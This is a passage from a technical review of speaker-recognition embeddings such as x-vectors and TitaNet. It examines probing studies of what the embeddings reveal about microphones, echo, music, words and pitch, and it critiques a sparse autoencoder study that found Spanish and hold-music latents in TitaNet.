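| Speaker | 10 | 99.6% | 98.5% |

The 91% accuracy in identifying which of 20 microphones was used is strong evidence that x-vectors carry recording conditions. The room score is harder to interpret because, as Peri and colleagues concede, some unknown factor may have differed between the two rooms. The language score may again reflect speaker identity, because the recordings come from volunteers, most of whom presumably contributed in only one language.

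The second network turns each x-vector into two shorter vectors. The first is trained to identify the speaker. The second is trained to rebuild the original x-vector when combined with a noisy copy of the first, which encourages it to hold everything else. An adversary is trained to predict each vector from the other, and the main network is trained to make that difficult. The table shows results for the first vector, which kept the information about the speaker but lost much of the information about the microphone. A probe could still identify the microphone 57% of the time, compared with about 5% by guessing.

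Peri and colleagues also shortened the x-vectors from 512 to 128 numbers by keeping only the directions along which they varied most. Accuracy in identifying the microphone fell to 83.3%, and accuracy in identifying the background sound fell to 92.2%. Most of this information therefore lies in the directions that were kept.

It may seem odd that a probe can still recognise the microphone, because systems of this kind correct for simple differences between microphones before the network processes the audio. A microphone that favours some frequencies multiplies the energy $X_{t,f}$ of the voice in frequency band $f$ by a constant $H_f$ in every frame $t$. The logarithm turns this into an addition:

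$$\log(H_f X_{t,f})=\log H_f+\log X_{t,f}$$

Raj and colleagues subtracted a running average over up to three seconds, which removes the constant $\log H_f$ together with the overall volume. This doesn't remove background noise $N_{t,f}$, which is added to the voice before the logarithm, as $\log(H_fX_{t,f}+N_{t,f})$, so no later subtraction can separate the two. It doesn't remove echo either, because echo spreads the sound of one frame over the frames that follow. The VOiCES microphones stood at different places in the room, so each recorded a different mixture of voice, echo and noise.

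TitaNet itself has been through a test of this kind, although without probes. Loweimi, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild*, built a search engine for speakers in the BBC's Northern Ireland archive, which holds 409 hours of film from 1948 to 1979 and more than 5,800 voices. The user supplies a clip of someone speaking, and the system ranks the archive files by cosine similarity. The researchers then altered the clips and left the archive alone, so any change in the results came from the sound and not from the speaker or the words. In one experiment they added simulated echo. The table gives the share of searches in which the top-ranked file contained the right person, by the time the echo takes to fade by 60 decibels:

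| Fade time | TitaNet (large) | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| No added echo | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 s | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| 0.5 s | 69.8% | 80.3% |
| 1 s | 18.6% | 72.1% |
| 2 s | 3.8% | 33.3% |

A one-second echo moved TitaNet embeddings so far that the search usually failed. Loweimi and colleagues call this surprising, since TitaNet's training included echo, and suggest that NVIDIA's developers look into it. The echo of a real lecture room had a milder effect, but TitaNet's score still fell to 55.2%, while ECAPA-TDNN's stayed at 81.6%. In an office, both models scored 83.4%.

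These results show that echo changes a TitaNet embedding a great deal, but not that anyone could work out the room from it, because echo can also blur the voice until there is little left to recognise. Running a probe for the amount of echo on the same altered clips would settle the matter and take little extra work.

Some changes to the audio lowered TitaNet's score relatively little. Reducing the sound samples from 16 bits to 8 lowered it to 84.7%, and removing all frequencies above 4 kHz, roughly as a telephone line does, lowered it to 78.3%. Loweimi and colleagues point out that TitaNet's training data included telephone recordings with these properties. When they removed everything above 2 kHz, which no ordinary telephone does, the score dropped to 42.6%.

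### Music under a voice

The experiment by Raj and colleagues is more convincing on added sounds than on sessions. A probe classified clips as containing music, babble, noise or no added sound. Every recording appeared in all four versions, so neither the speaker nor the sentence indicated the right label. The near-copies of a test clip in the training data all had a different label from it, so a probe that relied on recognising the recording would have tended to give the wrong answer.

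The probe detected the added sound better from x-vectors than from i-vectors when the x-vector network was trained on unaltered speech. Babble was the easiest to detect, which the researchers attributed to overlapping speech being acoustically very different from noisy speech. They then doubled the training data with copies that contained noise or simulated echo and trained the network again, and the probe's accuracy fell. They interpreted this as the network capturing less information about noise and more about speakers.

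Training on clips with added music, noise and echo still leaves much of the information about the background in the embedding. Peri and colleagues tested an x-vector network trained this way, and a probe identified the background sound 94.9% of the time. The music in that test was played through a loudspeaker in a real room, so the result can't be explained by mixing files on a computer. The figure covers all four backgrounds together, and the paper gives no separate score for music.

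Attention pooling does little to filter out music that plays while someone is talking. *Speaker Embeddings With Weakly Supervised Voice Activity Detection For Efficient Speaker Diarization* (2024) tested ECAPA2, a newer relative of ECAPA-TDNN, on 1,000 audiobook clips with added sounds and measured how strongly the attention mechanism responded to frames that contained speech. With music or noise, the response dropped sharply only when the added sound was about 30 decibels louder than the voice, a level at which a listener can barely hear the speaker. Babble reduced the response at much lower volumes. At ordinary volumes, frames with music under the voice therefore keep their weight in the average.

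Background music does relatively little harm to recognition. Loweimi and colleagues mixed jazz, babble, street noise and white noise into their search clips, at levels from 15 decibels quieter than the voice to equally loud. Jazz did the least harm to both TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN, and babble and white noise did the most. Their explanation is that music is so unlike speech that the network can separate the two and discard the music, whereas babble consists of voices and is hard to tell apart from the target speaker's.

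"Discard" is probably too strong, since a probe easily identified the background sound in x-vectors. The two findings are compatible if music shifts the embedding by a small, consistent amount that a probe can detect but that barely changes the similarity scores. This remains a guess for TitaNet, because nobody seems to have probed it for music under speech. The hold-music feature that Pluth and colleagues found in TitaNet concerns music with nobody speaking, which is presumably easier to detect.

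Songs are a harder test, because the accompaniment is loud and often includes other voices. Ng (2026), in *Line-Level Singer Diarization in Multi-Member Pop Songs*, tried to group the lines of 43 K-pop songs by singer, using networks trained on speech. Ng first subtracted each song's average embedding from those of its lines, to remove the sound of the production that all its singers share. The scores below are B-cubed F1, which is 1 when every singer's lines end up together and apart from everyone else's:

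| Input | ECAPA2 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 0.551 | 0.557 |
| Vocals only | 0.641 | 0.573 |
| Lead vocal only | 0.661 | 0.595 |

Subtracting the average did not remove the effect of the accompaniment for ECAPA2, which still gained 0.09 when software removed the instruments. This subtraction cancels only what stays the same throughout a song, and the accompaniment changes from line to line. The ResNet, another common type of network, gained much less from removing the instruments, so sensitivity to music depends partly on the network.

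On a second collection, of 14 Japanese songs, Ng found that removing the other singers helped more than using a better program to isolate the vocals as a whole. This agrees with the finding that babble does more damage than jazz. ECAPA2 and a ResNet adapted to singing scored differently on the full mix, but both scored 0.871 on studio takes that contained only the singer's own voice. However, cleaning up the audio does not always help, as Gautam found that denoising made verification worse on live calls.

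Songs are difficult for speaker-verification networks partly because of the accompaniment and partly because the networks are trained on speech rather than singing. Torres, Lattner and Richard (2024), in *Singer Identity Representation Learning using Self-Supervised Techniques*, trained networks on isolated singing and found that they recognised singers better than speaker-verification networks did. Embeddings from speech-trained networks still capture some of a singer's identity. In *FruitsMusic* (2024), a study of Japanese idol groups, ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of short sung passages tended to cluster by singer for some group members.

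### Words

The sentence test by Raj and colleagues used the 100 most common sentences in their data. Ten of these were phrases that people throughout the collection had read, and they made up about 81% of the clips. On these ten phrases, x-vectors had a higher average F1 than i-vectors when the embeddings had 768 numbers (0.81 versus 0.70), but a lower one when they had 128 (0.48 versus 0.57). The best-recognised phrase was "Ok Google".

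These scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. A probe could identify a sentence by matching a recording to its near-copy in the training data. And Peri and colleagues object that, outside the ten common phrases, many sentences were unique to particular speakers, so recognising the speaker also narrows down the sentence. They repeated the test with only the ten phrases and without the near-copies. A probe on x-vectors identified the phrase 98.0% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. The same speakers appeared in training and test, but recognising them didn't help because they had all read every phrase.

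So an x-vector reveals which of ten known phrases somebody read. Results for single words were mixed. When Raj and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 50 most frequent words, x-vectors did well on "google", "lawyers" and "password" and badly on "and", "he" and "in". Most of the distinctive words occur in the common phrases, so a probe can detect them by recognising the phrase. "And" can occur in any sentence, so a probe would need a trace of the word itself, and the low scores suggest that this trace is faint.

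Embeddings also carry information about individual speech sounds. Among the consonants, those in "zoo", "see" and "no" were the easiest to recover from both x-vectors and i-vectors. Hissing sounds have much of their energy at high frequencies, where vowels have little, so a clip with many of them plausibly has a recognisably different average.

Stan reports a rank correlation of 0.798 for TitaNet on what the paper calls linguistic contents, the highest of the six networks. The probe predicted each prompt's number on the list that the speakers read. The speaker's identity can't explain this result, because all 46 people read the same 712 prompts. But a prompt number is an odd target for a correlation, because a prediction of 300 for prompt 310 counts as nearly right even though the two sentences may have no words in common.

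Neighbouring prompts do probably share a recording session. Stan does not report the reading order, but the natural way to record a numbered list is from top to bottom. Suppose each speaker did so in $k$ sessions of equal length, and the probe recognises only the session. Its best guess is then the middle number of that session, and the correlation between guess and truth is

$$\rho=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{k^2}}$$

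With two sessions this gives 0.87, more than any of the six networks achieved. Stan's own plots show that the embeddings cluster by session, at least for many speakers. A probe that identified the session in most cases, without using any information about the words, might therefore have produced the whole result.

The words may have contributed too. The training set held about 36 readings of each test sentence by other people, so a probe could have learned how that sentence affects an embedding. Testing on new speakers would help separate the explanations, because the probe would not have been trained on their sessions. Scoring the 712 prompts as separate categories would also help, because predicting prompt 310 for prompt 300 would then get no credit for being close. Without such tests, 0.798 is weak evidence that TitaNet encodes words and somewhat better evidence that it encodes sessions.

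The words seem to matter little to TitaNet's decisions when the recordings are long enough. Loweimi and colleagues ran their archive search both with an average embedding for each speaker in a file and with separate embeddings for each stretch of speech. The right person ranked first in 86.9% of searches with the averages and 86.4% with the separate embeddings. Because the words differ greatly from one stretch to the next, the researchers conclude that the embeddings are largely insensitive to them. The comparison is indirect, but its result agrees with that of a verification experiment with x-vectors.

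In that experiment, Raj and colleagues built a system that should accept a caller only if the right person reads the right phrase. It made more errors when the right person read a wrong phrase than when a wrong person read the right one. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite with i-vectors. The two systems differed in training data and scoring. Raj and colleagues' network learned from interviews and other unscripted speech on YouTube, while the i-vector system learned from 97 people reading the same 30 sentences. Raj and colleagues also scored with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis instead of plain cosine similarity. This method learns from labelled examples which directions in the embedding vary between recordings of one person, and gives those directions less weight.

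### Length, pitch, pace and loudness

An embedding has the same number of entries however long the recording is, but it still contains information about the recording's length. In Stan's tests, the rank correlation between predicted and true duration was 0.704 for TitaNet, the lowest of the six networks, and 0.862 for NVIDIA's version of ECAPA-TDNN. Using x-vectors, Raj and colleagues predicted the length of most clips to within half a second. The largest errors were on clips of ten seconds or more, and the network had trained on chunks of two to four seconds.

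Pooling probably explains part of this. The sounds in a short clip do not average out, so its embedding can be further from the speaker's usual position. Stan found that the outliers in the plots were mostly short recordings.

Stan also concludes that the number of characters in the text can't be recovered, because TitaNet's F1 on that task was only 0.010. This is hard to reconcile with the result for duration, since longer texts take longer to read. The F1 was probably so low because the task treated every character count as a separate category, so an answer of 41 characters for a text of 42 counted as wrong.

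Average pitch was the easiest property to read from the embedding, with a rank correlation of 0.964 for TitaNet. Pitch is largely a trait of the speaker, and Stan counts this result as a success. Part of the correlation must come from pitch differences between men and women, and between individual speakers.

Variation in how people speak is less visible. Chiu and colleagues probed five speaker-recognition networks, among them two sizes of ECAPA-TDNN but not TitaNet, and compared them with 11 general-purpose speech networks, which had learned from unlabelled audio. The probes had to sort clips into high, normal and low. The table gives the range of accuracies on 23,603 validation clips:

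| Property | Speaker-recognition networks | General-purpose networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 83.7–86.3% | 92.2–94.1% |
| Pace | 67.5–68.7% | 84.8–87.7% |
| Loudness | 64.6–67.4% | 67.1–73.4% |

Training on speaker labels apparently discards a good deal of information about pace, which varies with the occasion and helps little in recognising anyone. The comparison somewhat favours the general-purpose networks, because Chiu and colleagues chose each network's best layer for every property, and those layers provide the probe with 768 to 1,280 numbers. They also split the data by recording rather than by speaker, so even the modest scores for pace and loudness may partly reflect people who always talk fast or loudly.

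Earlier studies had made speaking rate seem much easier to read from the embedding. Raj and colleagues reported close to 100% accuracy for x-vectors on a three-way test of speaking rate. But their slow and fast clips were ordinary recordings played at 0.5 and 1.5 times normal speed, which also changes the pitch of the voice. They note that this alters the speaker's characteristics and makes the task a kind of speaker recognition. Chiu and colleagues tested natural speech, in which people talk only a little faster or slower, and their probes were wrong almost a third of the time.

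## How did a sparse autoencoder find language and music in TitaNet?

A probe can only look for a property that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead learns from unlabelled embeddings to express each one as a combination of a few recurring components, and the researcher then works out what those components represent. Pluth and colleagues at Vail Systems trained a range of these autoencoders on TitaNet embeddings of telephone calls. Their Spanish and hold-music features are two such components.

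### How the autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the input from that list. In most autoencoders the list is shorter than the input, so the network has to compress. A sparse autoencoder can use a list longer than the input, but only a few latents may be non-zero for any one input.

The method became popular through research on language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a small language model whose individual neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction, a combination of many neurons. These directions overlap slightly, which does little harm if few features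 occur at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions, and the same reasoning could apply to the 192 numbers of a TitaNet embedding.

Pluth and colleagues built on OpenAI's code for sparse autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the equations for OpenAI's design. For an embedding $\mathbf{e}$, the encoder computes the latents $\mathbf{v}$ and the decoder computes the rebuilt embedding $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$:

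$$\mathbf{v}=\text{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{b})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{b}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise the squared error $\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2$. The encoder matrix gives every latent a score, and TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the column of the decoder matrix that belongs to latent $i$, the rebuilt embedding is

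$$\hat{\mathbf{e}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i v_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Suppose there are four latents, $K$ is 2, and the scores for a recording are 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. TopK turns them into 0.9, 0, 0.6 and 0, and the decoder returns $\mathbf{b}+0.9\,\mathbf{d}_1+0.6\,\mathbf{d}_3$. Losing the small contributions of the second and fourth latents causes part of the rebuilding error.

These equations contain no terms for language or music. A latent comes to represent a property of the recordings if that property moves many embeddings in the same direction, because one latent can then account for the movement in all of them. This gives the method an advantage over a probe, which can detect even a negligible trace of a property, because a latent must reduce the reconstruction error enough to justify using one of the $K$ places.

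It is unclear, though, how much of the embedding the latents explain, because Pluth and colleagues report that the error on validation data was stable but not how large it was. Gao and colleagues divide their errors by the error of always predicting the average. The same calculation for TitaNet would show what share of the variation the autoencoder leaves out.

The older design uses a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, in place of TopK:

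$$\mathbf{v}=\text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|v_i|$$

The last term penalises active latents, which pushes more of them to zero. Pluth and colleagues trained autoencoders of both designs but dropped the ReLU ones because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never activated for any recording.

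The ReLU may not have caused the dead latents. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders that had about as few dead latents as their TopK ones, or fewer. They also found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They credit their low numbers mostly to starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues, who used a ReLU, periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. Pluth and colleagues don't mention any such remedy. TopK was still a sensible choice, since it fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking them.

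### The recordings and the search for latents

The recordings were calls to a customer support centre. Pluth and colleagues tuned TitaNet on telephone speech, and it reached an EER below 1% on speakers it had not trained on. They then cut the calls into segments of 4 to 8 seconds, skipping silence, and computed about 1.1 million embeddings from about 29,000 speakers. They trained the autoencoders on these embeddings without labels. The audio is private, so outsiders can't listen to the segments that activate a latent.

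They trained autoencoders with 100 to 1,200 latents and with $K$ between 5 and 35, because nobody has a good way to calculate the best values in advance. They excluded the largest models from the results because they considered them under-trained. The largest remaining model had about three times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions.

The original plan was to take a latent, listen to recordings that activated it, and work out what they had in common. This mostly failed. Pluth and colleagues report that most latents corresponded to nothing they could hear. They therefore went back to labels and chose two properties that people can label without much doubt, the language and the presence of music. The labelled recordings came from speakers outside the autoencoders' training data:

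| Recordings | For choosing the latent | For testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, women | 382 | 279 |
| Spanish, men | 166 | 121 |
| English, women | 457 | 283 |
| English, men | 166 | 117 |
| Hold music | 109 | 200 |
| Voice | 257 | 200 |

The researchers used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to label the language provisionally, then checked the labels by hand. To find music, they collected segments in which Whisper had transcribed no speech and separated those containing music from those containing noise.

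For each autoencoder, they trained a logistic regression to tell Spanish from English using the latents instead of the embedding. They used the regression only to find the latent that mattered most for the decision. The final detector classifies a recording as Spanish if that latent is not zero. They did the same for music.

This detector is much less likely than an ordinary probe to succeed by memorising which speakers use which language. The labels only decide which of, say, 200 latents to use, and that choice carries less than 8 bits of information, almost no capacity for memorising speakers. The detector differs from a linear probe in that its output also depends on the other latents, because a latent is non-zero only if its score is among the $K$ highest for that recording. Raising $K$ lowers the score a latent needs, which probably helps explain why the Spanish latent detected more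 Spanish recordings at high $K$ and why the music latent did worse at low $K$.

### Latents 15 and 74

Pluth and colleagues give detailed results for one autoencoder, with 200 latents and $K=20$. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that really have the property, and recall is the share of recordings with the property that the latent flags. The paper gives only percentages, but the numbers of recordings make it possible to work out the counts behind them:

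| | Latent 15 (Spanish) | Latent 74 (hold music) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.2% | 92.3% |
| Recall | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| Correctly flagged | 382 of 400 | 108 of 109 |
| Wrongly flagged | 3 of 400 | 9 of 257 |

The Spanish result is impressive for a single feature that the autoencoder learned without labels. Its precision is uncertain because there were only three false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. The uncertainty could be greater still, because Pluth and colleagues do not report how many speakers the 400 recordings in each language came from.

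The reported recall of 99.1% for music can't come from the 200 test clips, because flagging 198 of them would give 99.0% and flagging 199 would give 99.5%. It does match flagging 108 of the 109 music clips in the set that the paper lists as training data. That set also has 257 voice clips, and 9 false alarms among them would give the reported precision of 92.3%. Either the researchers scored the wrong set or the two columns of their table are swapped. The choice of set should not change the result much for such a simple detector, but it matters for estimating the rate of false alarms.

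### Why Spanish splits in two

Almost every autoencoder in the grid detected music easily, but in most of them the best latent for Spanish had a recall of only about 70%. Recall for Spanish reached the mid-90s only in autoencoders with few latents and a high $K$.

Pluth and colleagues found the reason when they checked which speakers were missing and saw that most of the Spanish-speaking men had dropped out. With 100 latents, latent 3 stood for Spanish, and with 200 it was latent 15. (The latents are numbered separately in each autoencoder.) With 300, two latents replaced the general one, with latent 60 standing for Spanish spoken by men and latent 65 for Spanish spoken by women.

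The composition of the test set confirms this. Women made 279 of the 400 Spanish recordings, so a latent that flagged every Spanish-speaking woman and no men would have a recall of 69.8%. Most of the autoencoders settled at almost exactly that level.

Bricken and colleagues named this "feature splitting". Their example was base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, while one with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* also reports splitting in embeddings of whole documents, which are more like speaker embeddings than a language model's inner layers are.

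The limit of $K$ active latents is a likely cause of the splitting. To rebuild the embedding of a woman speaking Spanish, a small autoencoder might use one latent for Spanish and another for what women's voices have in common. A longer list of latents has room for one that represents Spanish-speaking women, which can replace both and leave an active latent free for something else. Pluth and colleagues observed that, up to about 300 latents, splitting started at longer lists when $K$ was larger. The limit would also explain this, because saving one active latent matters less when more are allowed.

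In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) propose checking for splitting by training a logistic regression on the single best latent, then on the best two, and looking for a jump in F1. In one language model, a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L" did much better together than either did alone. For TitaNet, one could count a recording as Spanish if latent 60 or latent 65 is active. Recall should then return to the mid-90s. Pluth and colleagues show how the recordings move between latents, but do not report the combined recall.

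Chanin and colleagues also describe a less visible failure called absorption. A latent in one autoencoder seemed to stand for words starting with "s", but it did not activate for "short", which had its own latent that encoded the first letter instead. Latent 15 missed 18 Spanish recordings, and something similar could explain some of those misses. Pluth and colleagues noticed that some of the missed recordings mixed English words into the Spanish, which is a good explanation for those. The others are worth checking for a narrower latent that was active instead.

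An auditor who uses the top Spanish latent from a larger autoencoder could therefore miss nearly all the male Spanish speakers without noticing. A test set with few men would hide the problem, and so would reporting only precision.

### Why English has no latent

None of the autoencoders had a latent for English. Pluth and colleagues suggest that English is the default, because most of the training recordings were in English, and that the Spanish latent marks a departure from it.

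The equations make this plausible. The decoder adds the offset $\mathbf{b}$ to every rebuilt embedding, and the offset doesn't use up any of the $K$ places. If most recordings are English, the error is smallest when $\mathbf{b}$ lies near a typical English embedding. A Spanish recording then needs a correction, which one latent can supply. With 20 of 200 latents active at a time, the average latent is active in one recording out of ten. An English latent would be active in most recordings, and would waste a place in each on information the offset already contains.

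The latents depend on the autoencoder's training data as well as on TitaNet. An autoencoder trained mostly on Spanish calls would presumably produce an English latent and no Spanish one, even with the same TitaNet. Pluth and colleagues expect that a French latent might appear if the training data included French speakers, but they did not test this. A missing latent is therefore no evidence that the embedding lacks the information.

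Pluth and colleagues also could not see how the latents encode properties that vary by degrees, such as pitch, loudness, pace and emotion. They considered that the autoencoder might sort such a property into bins, but found no obvious sign of this. The embeddings almost certainly encode pitch, since Stan's probe predicted it so well. *LISE* (2026) argues that long sparse lists are unsuitable for voices because such properties are continuous, and uses between 5 and 50 components instead.

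### Spanish or a Spanish accent?

The labelled recordings differ in more than language. Presumably, almost all the people speaking Spanish were native speakers, as were most of those speaking English. A latent that responded to accent, or to anything else that callers from one group share, would score nearly as well as one that responded to language. Spanish-speaking callers might also have used a separate support line that sounded different.

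The errors seem to be related to accent. Pluth and colleagues report that 91.0% of the false positives seemed to be native Spanish speakers speaking English, and that the rest were other non-native speakers of English.

However, the 91.0% can't describe latent 15 on the test set, because three false positives can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A share of 91.0% requires at least 67 false positives, 61 of them from native Spanish speakers. At latent 15's false alarm rate, it would take about 9,000 English recordings to produce 67, and the two labelled sets together contain 1,023. The researchers may have pooled the errors of many autoencoders, but the paper doesn't mention it.

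Even if the percentage is right for some larger set of errors, it doesn't show how many recordings in the test set were of native Spanish speakers speaking English, and that number matters most. If there were three and latent 15 flagged all of them, it would look like an accent detector. If there were 100 and it flagged three, it would be almost unaffected by accent. Precision and recall would be the same in both cases.

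The Spanish recordings that the latent missed are some evidence that it responds to language, since mixing in English words seems to have kept it from activating. But people who mix the two languages are probably bilingual, and their Spanish may also sound different from other speakers' Spanish.

Latent 15 may also not be specific to Spanish. The test contained no third language, so a latent for "not native English" would have performed just as well. The false positives from other non-native speakers fit that description better than "Spanish". Bricken and colleagues ask that a feature's description hold up on diverse data, including examples chosen to test it. Calls in Portuguese or Hindi would provide such a test here.

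Recordings of bilingual people speaking each of their languages would also settle this. Latent 15 should switch on and off with the language if it represents language, and stay on if it represents accent or group. Vail Systems may well have suitable calls already, because the errors included native Spanish speakers talking in English.

### Music or the absence of speech?

The evidence that latent 74 stands for music is weaker. Hold music never plays while the caller is talking, so none of the music clips contained a voice, while all the comparison clips contained speech. A latent that detects the absence of speech would have done equally well on the test.

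The segments in which Whisper had transcribed no speech contained both noise and music, but Pluth and colleagues used only the music. Running latent 74 on the noise clips would be a simple way to check whether it responds to music specifically or to anything that isn't speech. *AudioSAE* (2026) sorted latents in two general audio networks in roughly this way, according to whether speech, music or other sounds activated them. Clips with music playing under a voice would show whether latent 74 still responds to music when someone is speaking.

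The latent could respond to something narrower than music, such as steady chords compressed by a telephone codec, and not activate for a drum solo. A support centre may play only a few tunes that share such a feature, and Pluth and colleagues do not report whether the same tunes occur in both sets.

The precision of 92.3% also depends on how common music is in the set. Music made up 109 of the 366 clips that fit the published figures, or 30%. In real calls it might be far rarer. If a share $\pi$ of all segments is music, the latent flags a share $R$ of the music (its recall) and a share $F$ of everything else, and its precision is

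$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

If 1% of 10,000 segments are music, the latent would flag 99 of those 100. If the published precision came from a balanced test set, as the paper indicates, $F$ would be 8.3%, so the latent would also flag 818 of the 9,900 segments with a voice, and only 11% of the flagged segments would be music. If the figures came from the smaller set, $F$ would be 9 in 257, or 3.5%, so the latent would flag 347 segments with a voice, and 22% of the flagged segments would be music.

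The Spanish latent is less affected because its false alarms are rarer. With $F$ at 0.75%, 56% of the flagged segments would be Spanish if 1% of all segments were, and 93% would be if 10% were. But a system that used latent 74 to delete music before enrolment would discard several voice segments for every segment of music. Requiring the latent to exceed some value above zero would reduce false alarms but miss some music. Pluth and colleagues report results only for a threshold of zero.

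### The missing comparison with the raw embedding

Pluth and colleagues state that language and music are "not evident in the original embedding" and that the autoencoder brings them out. Supporting this claim requires looking for them in the original embedding, which the paper doesn't report doing. A logistic regression on the embedding's 192 numbers would have been the obvious baseline, since the researchers already had the labels and were running logistic regressions on the latents. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) describes a logistic regression that takes TitaNet embeddings directly, though it separates real voices from synthetic ones rather than detecting language or music.

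Results from language models suggest that the missing baseline, a logistic regression on the raw embeddings, would probably have beaten latent 15. Chanin and colleagues compared latents for the first letter of a word with logistic regressions on the raw activations, and no autoencoder they tested matched the regressions. A similar result for TitaNet would not be surprising, because a regression can combine all 192 numbers in the embedding. The autoencoder would still have provided a convenient description of the information, but not a better way to detect it.

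A fairer test of whether the autoencoder concentrates the information is to compare the best single latent with the best single number in the embedding. Gao and colleagues made this comparison for 61 yes-or-no questions about text, and single latents predicted the answers substantially better than single channels of the language model. The same would probably hold for Spanish in TitaNet. TitaNet's training loss depends only on angles, which stay the same if all the embeddings and the speakers' directions are rotated together, so there is little reason to expect language to line up with any one of the embedding's 192 numbers.

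Gautam claims nearly the opposite. Using only the first 92 of the small TitaNet's 192 numbers left the EER unchanged on a service whose users were mostly male Hindi speakers, and Gautam suggests that the later numbers mainly encode language and sex. Gautam based this on visual inspection, without a probe, and calls the link observational. If the order of the numbers is arbitrary, any 92 of them might have done as well, and testing random sets of 92 would check this. The comparison also used very short clips, with an EER around 30%, so a modest loss of information would be hard to notice.

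The autoencoder's small size is another reason for caution. It has 200 latents for an embedding of 192 numbers, only 4% more. The method assumes that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and 200 latents could hardly reveal the extra features. Bricken and colleagues used up to 256 times as many latents as neurons and trained on 8 billion examples, compared with 1.1 million here. Pluth and colleagues acknowledge the difference and explain that they lacked the data for larger models.

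Having few latents does not invalidate the findings. Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with as many latents as neurons, and it had recognisable features, including the one for base64. In the TitaNet autoencoder, the useful constraint was the limit of 20 active latents. Other ways of choosing a couple of hundred directions might also have isolated Spanish, but the paper does not compare them.

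Pluth and colleagues also describe the latents in general as each having a single meaning, which goes well beyond the evidence. They identified two of the 200 latents in their main example, and they report that most of the rest matched nothing audible. Those latents may represent subtle aspects of a voice that people have no words for, or mixtures that mean nothing in particular. The researchers also set the values of latents 15 and 74 by hand, which moved the rebuilt embeddings from one group towards the other.

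## What happens when the language or music feature is switched on or off?

Setting the Spanish latent to 1 moves the embeddings of English recordings past the average position of real Spanish ones. The hold-music latent similarly moves embeddings towards those of real music, but not as far. Most of this follows from how a sparse autoencoder is built, and the experiment doesn't show whether a verification system would still recognise the speaker after the change.

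Setting a latent by hand and observing the result is called steering. Pluth and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. Convert a recording's TitaNet embedding into latents.
2. Set the chosen latent to +1 to switch the feature on, or to −1 to switch it off, and leave the other latents alone.
3. Decode the latents into a new embedding $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$.
4. Check whether $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is closer to the average Spanish embedding $\mathbf{m}_S$ or to the average English embedding $\mathbf{m}_E$.

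The measure in the last step is the relative similarity:

$$R=\cos(\hat{\mathbf{e}},\mathbf{m}_S)-\cos(\hat{\mathbf{e}},\mathbf{m}_E)$$

It is positive for an embedding closer to the Spanish average and negative for one closer to the English average. For the music latent, the two averages are those of hold music and voice. The mean scores were:

| Recordings | Latent set to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
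| Spanish | −1 | 0.160 | −0.520 |
| English | +1 | −0.091 | 0.475 |
| Hold music | −1 | 0.505 | −0.185 |
| Voice | +1 | −0.276 | 0.252 |

All four means changed sign, so on average each group ended up closer to the opposite group than to its own.

### Why the scores had to move

The decoder multiplies each latent by a fixed direction and adds the results. If latent $i$ has the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and its value changes from $v_{\text{old}}$ to $v_{\text{new}}$, the rebuilt embedding moves by exactly

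$$(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The averages of the two groups are made of the same directions. Apart from the rebuilding error, the difference between them is

$$\mathbf{m}_S-\mathbf{m}_E\approx\sum_i\big(\bar v_i^{\,S}-\bar v_i^{\,E}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\bar v_i^{\,S}$ and $\bar v_i^{\,E}$ are the average values of latent $i$ in Spanish and English recordings. Pluth and colleagues chose latent 15 because it is active in almost all Spanish recordings and almost no English ones. Its direction is therefore part of what separates the two averages, and adding more of it will push an embedding towards the Spanish side unless the other latents happen to cancel it out. The change of direction in the table is close to guaranteed by how the latent was chosen.

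Real Spanish and English recordings differ by 0.251 in mean score. Steering raised the English recordings by 0.566, more than twice that difference, so on average they scored higher than real Spanish recordings. Voice and hold music differ by 0.781, but steering raised the voice recordings by only 0.528, so on average they still scored below real hold music.

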